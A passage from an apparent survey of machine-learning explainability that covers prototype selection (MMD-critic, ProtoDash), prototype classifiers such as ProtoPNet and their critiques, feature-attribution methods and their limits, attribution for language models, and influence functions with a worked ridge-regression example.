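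Even there, the theorem can cover only the gains that follow the first choice, because a single prototype scores $2/n - 1$, which is below the empty set's score of zero whenever $n$ exceeds 2. The documentation of Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a current implementation, recommends the Gaussian kernel because it "meets this requirement", but for most useful values of $\gamma$ it does not. The greedy search may still work well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

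### The digit test and the pilot study

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes without the criticisms. They chose prototypes from the USPS collection of handwritten digits and gave each new digit the label of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of two older selection methods, and it fell especially quickly with the first few prototypes. A "global" kernel, which ignores labels, did slightly better than a "local" one, which sets the similarity of differently labelled digits to zero.

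The evidence for criticisms is mostly visual. In photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A viewer might plausibly want to know about these, and dogs in costumes may be fairly common in such a dataset.

The pilot study asked whether criticisms help people. Four men looked at groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of six groups. They did this with four kinds of display. Three contained the same number of images, and the fourth contained all of them. Jitkrittum reprints the results:

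| Display | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

Each man answered 18 questions after three practice ones. With 72 answers in total, or about 18 per display, the advantage of adding criticisms was about two correct answers. Even if all four men had done better with criticisms, four people would all lean the same way by chance one time in eight. (A slide by Kim and colleagues lists three participants, which would make it one in four.) Prototypes with criticisms beat random images by about six answers, which is more encouraging, but this result comes from the same four people. Adding criticisms also made the task slower.

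Another reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. The study never showed participants prototypes with random extra images, so it can't separate the benefit of MMD-critic's choices from that of variety. Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned a larger one. The pilot justifies running the larger study, but it is very weak evidence that criticisms improve understanding.

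### The kernel, the number of prototypes and their weights

The kernel determines which examples count as similar, and therefore which count as typical. If $\gamma$ is very large, no two examples count as similar. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, all examples count as similar, and $J$ is close to 1 for any set of prototypes. At both extremes, the choice of prototypes is nearly arbitrary.

The results also depend on what the kernel compares. Kim and colleagues used raw pixels for the digits, but for the dogs they used lists of 2,048 numbers that a trained image network had computed from each photograph. Jitkrittum asked how much of the result was due to that network. Xplique lets users measure similarity inside the model they want to explain, so the prototypes describe how that model arranges the data. This could matter for the sheep and cows, because a small red square barely changes the distance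 between two photographs in raw pixels, while a network that relies on the square probably places photographs with and without it far apart.

The user also sets the number of prototypes, and Kim and colleagues left rules for choosing it to future work. Choosing it is hard partly because MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. For example, if three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, four prototypes cannot match those shares as closely as three can.

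Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, removed this restriction by giving each prototype its own non-negative weight $w_j$. Their method maximises

$$l(w) = \sum_j w_j \mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data. At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest value of $\mu_j - \sum_i w_i k(x_i, x_j)$ and then recomputes all the weights. This value is the witness function again, with the weights in place of equal shares.

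On the ten points, ProtoDash takes one prototype from each group, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and matches the data exactly. Adding the three prototypes in turn raises $l$ by 0.18, 0.045 and 0.005. A user who stops when the gain drops below 0.01 keeps the first two, and the lone point becomes the criticism because it is now the only one with a nonzero witness value. Gurumoorthy and colleagues offer such a minimum gain as an alternative to fixing the number of prototypes in advance.

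ProtoDash accepts any symmetric positive definite kernel, but this generality weakens its guarantee. Its greedy search achieves at least a fraction $1 - e^{-3cr/4C}$ of the best score. Here $r$ measures how close the score is to being submodular, and $c$ and $C$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the similarity tables for small sets of examples. Near-copies in the data push $c$, and therefore the guaranteed fraction, towards zero.

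ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues selected 200 prototypes from 1,500 handwritten digits to represent target sets in which a single digit became more and more common. When the digits were balanced, a nearest-prototype classifier did slightly worse with ProtoDash than with K-medoids, a standard clustering method, but it did much better with ProtoDash when one digit dominated. MMD-critic did not adapt to the imbalance, but its original form does not use a target set, so the comparison with it mainly shows the benefit of using one.

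In a test at a large retailer, researchers used ProtoDash to find regular customers who resembled members of the loyalty programme. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the programme the next year. This is impressive, because the researchers knew of only 9,878 such changes in the previous year among some 80 million customers. But the selected customers also visited far more often and spent far more than most, so ranking customers by spending might have found many of the same people.

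Later work applies the approach to new problems. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* uses weighted examples to compare several datasets, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic's original objective to pick image regions that illustrate a network's internal concepts.

### Classifiers that add up similarities

A prototype explains a prediction directly only if the classifier uses it to decide. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) introduced such a classifier, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). Its prototypes represent parts of images, such as a bird's head or wing.

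In their main test, the task was to identify 200 species of bird. A conventional image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers in each cell that describes the corresponding region. Each prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length, and each species has ten of them. ProtoPNet compares every prototype with every cell and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\, \ln\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

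Here $z$ runs over the 49 cells and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score for species $k$ is a weighted sum, $\sum_j w_{kj} s_j$, and the classifier predicts the species with the highest score.

Training has three stages:

1. The network and the prototypes change together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss includes one term that draws some part of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and another that pushes its parts away from the prototypes of other species.
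2. Each prototype moves to the nearest grid cell from a training photograph of its species, so it now corresponds to a real patch of a real image.
3. The weights $w_{kj}$ adjust while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, which discourages reasoning of the form "it is this bird because it doesn't look like that one".

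The second stage could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, the result applies only to predictions with a large lead, roughly 14 to 16 points or more.

A prediction can be traced to parts of a photograph by enlarging each prototype's 7 × 7 similarity map to the photograph's size and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a score of 6.499 and another matched the wing with a score of 4.392. The explanation shows each matched patch beside the training patch it resembles, along with the score and the weight, so anyone can check that the products of scores and weights add up to the total.

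Any loss of accuracy was small. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of them, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate with four, by up to 3.5. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time, but also tripled the number of prototypes for a person to read.

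ProtoPNet thus links a prediction to regions of the query and to patches of training photographs. The model uses those patches to compute the prediction, but the link shows only that the query resembles them, not that the photographs they came from influenced the prediction. If someone deleted the photograph behind a prototype and retrained the model, a patch from another photograph might well take its place.

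### Similarity that people cannot see

The explanation "this looks like that" also assumes that patches with similar numbers look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNets for the same birds. The researchers added faint noise to test photographs to move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph and the stomach in the altered one, with a higher score than before. The altered photographs looked the same to people, and the networks still named the right species.

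This experiment needs someone to attack the explanation on purpose, and researchers already knew that such noise can fool neural networks. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment shows a problem that could arise by accident. They saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged. When they tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of the first 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell too, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked almost identical.

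The networks had learned to use the traces of compression as a shortcut, but the explanations didn't reveal this because the rectangles still lay on plausible parts of the bird. If a ProtoPNet learned the red square from the sheep photographs, a prototype would probably point to the corner and a person would notice, but a prototype can't locate a fault spread thinly over the whole image. A hospital could unknowingly create such a fault by scanning healthy patients on one machine and sick patients on another.

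Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. They urged caution about prototype explanations but did not reject them, which seems about right for evidence from three networks and one dataset.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated a newer prototype classifier, ProtoViT, so that it identified bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with prototypes from photographs of cars. The score was still a weighted sum of similarities, as designed, but telling a person that a bird's wing looks like a car's bumper does not explain the classification. Although the manipulation was deliberate, it shows that a classifier can have good accuracy and a readable sum without having meaningful prototypes.

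### Replies and successors

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that the main open problem was the quality and number of the prototypes. A rectangle around a bird's wing does not show whether the model matched its colour, shape or texture. Some methods show several patches for each prototype so that a person can look for what they share, and others separate colour from the other visual features. With both approaches, the viewer still has to guess what the prototype means.

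The rectangle may also be in the wrong place. Enlarging the 7 × 7 map assumes that each cell describes only the region at the same position, but a deep network can mix in information from much further away. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) instead traces a prototype's score back through the layers of the network. More accurate drawing does not help if the model is using the background. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), the original ProtoPNet design, rebuilt on a modern vision transformer, responded mostly to areas outside the bird. The paper's own method separates the bird from the background, and its prototypes covered the head, wing, tail and legs in the examples shown. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation to give prototypes clear outlines, but its segments often covered too much of the object to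 isolate a small part such as a beak.

Some prototypes mix several concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses feedback from users to split them. Other prototypes duplicate each other, partly because early models gave every class a fixed number of prototypes. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) introduces a model that keeps prototypes geometrically distinct and varies how many it uses, typically three for a bird and four for a car. In an evaluation with 50 people, the model did better than ProtoPNet on how distinct the parts were, how sufficient the evidence was and how brief the explanation was.

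Such ratings are an imperfect guide, as the recipe study showed, and people can also prefer prototypes from a less accurate model. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), final-year medical students preferred prototypes that a model had learned without diagnostic labels, although it predicted slightly less accurately than one trained with labels. A possible reason is that training with labels favours whatever separates the diagnoses, even if a doctor would not recognise it as typical. If so, the prototypes the students preferred did not give the fullest account of what makes a classifier accurate.

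Tasks with right answers give firmer evidence. *DisParQ* (2026) combined ratings of consistency with a part-retrieval task for 120 people, who did not know which method had produced each prototype. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two explanations matched an image. One explanation came from the classes the model had responded to most, and the other came from random classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, participants chose correctly more often than chance. ProDG adds prototypes to an already trained classifier and generates them without access to its training data. This makes it easier to apply than ProtoPNet, but the generated images cannot be traced to training examples.

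Elhadri and colleagues found that part-prototype models are still rarely used in practice. Of the 53 papers they reviewed, 42 dealt only with images. Most classifiers do not decide by prototypes, so explaining their predictions requires methods that work without changing the model.

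## Finding the input features behind a prediction

Feature attribution scores the parts of a query's input without changing the model. The user must choose which output to explain, what baseline represents an absent feature, and which method to use. Software usually has defaults for all three, and changing any of them can change the scores.

### The output and the baseline

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Explaining the probability can hide features that matter to the logit. In the toy sheep classifier, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to a feature is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the logit. When $p$ is 0.999, that factor is about 0.001, so every feature looks unimportant even though the prediction is very confident. With several labels, one can also explain the difference between two logits, for example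 to find which features favor "sheep" over "cow".

The baseline is necessary because removing a patch from a photograph means putting something else in its place. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for each word of a text. It recommends checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero. The paper's method gives a score of zero to any feature that already has its baseline value. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a black sheep's fleece therefore score zero, however much the model relies on them.

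Replacing part of an input can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change only because the input is unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked inputs during training.

### Five methods on one small function

Suppose a model has two features and computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. The output is 1 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. Changing either feature from 0 to 1 is enough to raise the output to 1, and changing the other as well adds nothing.

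**Occlusion** replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Here $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and the same holds for the other feature, so both get a score of zero. The duplicated sheep photograph caused the same problem among training examples. Replacing both features together would lower the output by 1, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of features.

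**Gradient maps** use the slope of the output with respect to each feature, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, at the input. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, which is past the point where the function goes flat, so both slopes are 0.

**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

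At a fraction $a$ of the way along, the two features add up to $2a$. The slope is 1 until $a = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, a property called completeness. In practice, software averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points, and comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs shows whether it used enough points.

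**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP. One adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each makes on arrival. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and there are $n$ features in all, then

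$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5.

**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple surrogate model around the input. It switches off random groups of words or image patches, runs the original model on each altered version $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ that minimises

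$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,z)^2/w^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the input, $w$ sets how quickly distant versions lose weight, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The example has only four versions to fit. If all four count equally, each feature scores 0.5. If $D^2$ is the number of features switched off, each feature scores 0.27 for $w^2 = 1$ and 0.12 for $w^2 = 0.5$.

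| Method | Score for each feature | Question that the score answers | Cost for $n$ features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | Would removing this feature alone change the output? | $n + 1$ runs of the model |
| Gradient | 0 | Would a tiny change in this feature change the output? | One run forwards and one back |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | What is this feature's share of the difference from the baseline, along a straight line? | 20 to 300 gradients |
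| Shapley values | 0.5 | What is its share, averaged over all orders of arrival? | $2^n$ runs if exact, so software samples |
| LIME | 0.12 to 0.5 | How much does it count in a simple model fitted nearby? | Thousands of runs; 5,000 in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests |

These scores are all valid, but they have different uses. Someone deciding whether to delete one feature needs the two zeros, which don't explain where the output of 1 came from.

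### Where the methods disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

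Researchers have argued mathematically for each method as the only right choice. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, including that the scores add up to the output. But their theorem assumes that a way of representing absent features has already been chosen, and it gives no basis for choosing one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. Their paper provides four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

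SHAP's attributions can depend heavily on how it treats absent features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, and then often approximate it by treating features as independent. Suppose half the training photographs show woolly sheep with a red square, the other half show smooth cows without one, and the model outputs 1 exactly when its input contains the square. For a woolly sheep with a square, the original definition gives wool and the square 0.25 each, because every training photograph with wool also has a square. The approximation gives wool 0 and the square 0.5. The approximation is better for debugging this model, since the model ignores wool.

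Many methods are also highly sensitive to arbitrary settings, and even a new random seed can change the explanation (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020, *SAM*). Correlated features add a problem that better software can't remove. If wool and the square always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on wool, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the square. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

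These methods still find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. Readers can recognize this as a shortcut without a theory of the correct baseline.

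### Maps from networks with random weights

A heat map that convincingly outlines an animal may not depend on the model, since an edge detector would produce a similar outline without using one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) tested whether maps depend on the model. They took an image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

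Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

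*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a response to an earlier version of the study, attributed the maps' apparent similarity to how it was measured. The earlier version ignored the signs of the scores. It also included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image and score zero for any network when the baseline is black. Without those pixels, the correlation between the maps fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when the same digit is multiplied by two sets of random numbers. With the signs restored and all pixels included, it fell to zero. This is a good defence of the scores, but a map that shows only their size could still mislead a viewer.

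Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the task used in these checks. When a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence that a method ignores the model. They joined pairs of photographs and trained a network to label each pair by only one of the two. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, which shows that its maps can depend on the model. Still, a user can't tell from its map of an ordinary photograph of a sheep whether the network has learned anything.

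*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the test also gives an excellent score to a method that produces pure noise, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The paper adds that randomising only the upper layers should leave some of the map unchanged, because a feature that the lower layers ignore can't affect the layers above. That argument doesn't cover the last stage of Adebayo and colleagues' test, when no trained layers remain. But in Binder and colleagues' own tests, which hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Failing the randomisation test is therefore a reasonable warning about a method, but the test is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

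### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques, Kim and colleagues (2022) made a more basic objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. People use attributions to predict what the model would do if a feature changed, but the popular methods may carry no information about that. Models with a single feature are enough to show why. If the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, a complete method can give only one score, the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

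| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output if $x$ rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| $\min(2x,\ 3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| $\max(x,\ 1 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises |

A positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, by applying some rule to the score. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, then

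$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case rates of recognising the first and the second behaviour. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 on each, which is already the limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof covers the worst case and leaves open whether trained models behave better, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it varied single pixels, while people who read heat maps usually care about regions.

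A better reply is that SHAP and integrated gradients divide up a difference from a baseline and were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. That is true, but people do use them to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem is a strong reason not to draw such conclusions.

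They propose changing the feature and running the model again. For ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the effects they define as important, with no false alarms. A general search therefore takes a lot of computation, but checking one suspected feature, such as a red square, takes far fewer runs.

### Language models

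For a language model, the features are usually the words or sentences of the prompt, and the output may be a long text. A common approach is to fix the response and explain its log-probability, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does for six models. If the model instead writes a new answer each time, the same set of words can produce different values, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some guarantees of Shapley values can then fail. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

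Scoring each feature separately also misses the effects of combinations, such as "not" with "bad". In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random sets of words or sentences and measured how well different explanations predicted the output. A linear model with one coefficient per feature soon stopped improving as they added data. Their method, which includes combinations, was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate. They also mention that SHAP did worse in earlier tests than predicting the average output. Those tests put SHAP at a disadvantage because random masks hide about half the input, while SHAP's weights favour sets with nearly all or nearly none of the features.

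Butler and colleagues' method still needs many runs of the model: at its largest setting, 16,384 for a text of 256 words. Their earlier method, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), extended the search for combinations from about 20 features to about 1,000 but needed roughly ten times as many runs to produce equally good explanations.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence through the words the model has already written. On two models with 8 billion parameters, this method beat direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

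In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried attribution on real failures in following instructions, mathematics, coding and long agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward a correct response, then used attribution to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. They found a clean pair of tokens for only about 200 of 926 failures, and the attributions were informative for only some of those. The low number is partly due to their strict criteria, but many failures evidently can't be traced to a single wrong token.

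It is also hard to tell which method is best. The usual test deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that in some versions of this test, a method can do well just because its scores are larger on average and so preserve more of the text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores for features inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model, with the effects of changing those features directly. They conclude that getting a feature's importance right is separate from getting the direction of its effect right, and that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for changing the features and measuring what happens.

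As of late 2026, attribution can suggest which words of a prompt to test, especially when the output is short and fixed. It can't yet be trusted to explain a long answer without such a test. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Features that are not in the input

Even a perfect attribution method would not explain the sheep and cows example. In the toy classifier, the trained parameters are −0.12 for wool and 0.50 for the red square, and the query is a woolly sheep with no square. With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients and Shapley values give wool −0.12 and the square 0. Both methods attribute the prediction entirely to the wool, much as the standard heat map in Bacha and George's experiment highlighted the sheep.

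Using a woolly sheep with a square as the baseline instead would reveal the problem, because the missing square would score −0.50. But only someone who already suspected the square would choose that baseline. Some faults also have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

Language models have a similar problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that deleting the prompt sentences that seem to support a model's statement has a limited effect, because the model can still produce plausible text from what it learned in training.

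A map of the input also cannot show where the model learned to rely on a feature. The wool parameter is negative because of one shaggy Highland cow in the training set, and no calculation that uses only the query and the finished model can identify that example.

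## Finding the training examples behind a prediction

The most direct way to trace a prediction to a training example is to retrain the model without the example and measure its leave-one-out effect. This method showed that the Highland cow caused the toy sheep classifier's mistake, but it is rarely practical to repeat it for every example in a large dataset. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images. If one training run takes three minutes, retraining once without each image takes more than 100 days.

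The measurement is also noisy. Removing one image out of 50,000 barely changes the model, while a new random seed can change it considerably. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) scored training examples for a small digit classifier. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with the effects of removing random groups of examples, but only at about 0.02 with the effects of removing single ones, and no method they compared did better. Noise in the single removals probably explains part of that gap. Averaging over many seeds would reduce the noise but take many times the compute.

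### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation has three steps.

**Reweight one example.** Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the loss of example $z_i$ and train to the minimum:

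$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the example's two terms cancel, which removes it.

**Follow the parameters.** At a minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero. The extra term adds $\varepsilon \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ to the gradient, so the parameters must shift by some $\Delta$ that cancels it. A small shift changes the gradient of the average loss by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Hence $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ gives

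$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

**Carry the shift over to the query.** The gradient of the query's loss gives the rate at which that loss changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the two gives the influence score:

$$I(z_i,z_q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

As before, a positive score means the example is helpful. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Removing an example moves the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them there, but the same gradient produces a much larger move in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

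Koh and Liang tested the scores on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters. They retrained it without each of the 500 examples with the largest scores, one at a time, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. They also used the scores to compare two classifiers that had both recognised the same photograph of a fish. The older kind, a support vector machine, relied on training images with similar pixels. Distance in pixels mattered much less for the neural network, and some of its most helpful training images were of dogs.

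### A regression to solve by hand

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large parameters. Suppose it has two parameters and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Two of the three training examples have features $(1, 0)$ and the label +1. The third has features $(0, 1)$ and the incorrect label −1. The query also has features $(0, 1)$, and its true label is +1.

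The minimum is at $w = (2/3, -1/2)$, so the model predicts −0.5 for the query. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 3 and 2. Each entry is the number of examples on that axis plus 1 for the penalty. This objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, so the formulas don't need the factor $1/n$.

The gradient for the mislabelled example is its error times its features, $(-0.5 + 1)(0, 1) = (0, 0.5)$. Dividing by the curvature of 2 gives a shift of 0.25, so the influence function estimates that removing the example would move the prediction from −0.5 to −0.25. Retraining without the example shifts the prediction twice as far, to 0, because no remaining example has a second feature and the penalty pulls that parameter to zero.

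Someone who spots a wrong label may prefer to correct it. Koh and Liang's formula for this moves the weight from the old version of the example to the new one, so it uses the difference between their gradients. With the label +1, the gradient is $(0, -1.5)$. The difference is −2 in the second parameter, which produces a shift of +1 and a prediction of +0.5. Retraining also gives exactly +0.5.

The estimate for removing the mislabelled example is less accurate than the estimate for changing its label, because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. Without the example, the second entry of the Hessian falls from 2 to 1, but the formula still divides by 2. Changing a label leaves the features, and therefore the curvature, unchanged.

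Leverage measures how much of the curvature comes from the example itself. In ridge regression it is $h_i = x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, which is also how far the model's prediction for an example moves when that example's label rises by 1. Here $h = 1/2$. Dividing the estimated shift of 0.25 by $1 - h$ gives 0.5, which makes the prediction 0, the same as retraining.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes making this correction routinely. In linear regression, the leverages of all examples add up to at most the number of parameters, so with a hundred examples per parameter the average leverage is at most 1% and the correction hardly matters. It can matter a great deal when there are as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds. Plain influence functions usually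 underestimated the effect, while the rescaled ones stayed close to the effect measured by retraining. The classifiers were all logistic regressions, for which the correction adds almost no computation.

Rescaling does not solve the problem of copies. For a query at $(1, 0)$, the ridge model predicts 0.67. If we remove both training examples at $(1, 0)$, the summed plain estimates put the new prediction at 0.44 and the summed rescaled estimates put it at 0.33, but retraining gives 0. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee does not cover this case because it holds only if different examples share little curvature, and identical examples share all of it.

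### Approximating the curvature

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert directly. Without storing the full matrix, Koh and Liang computed the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)$ once for each query, then took its dot product with every training example's gradient.

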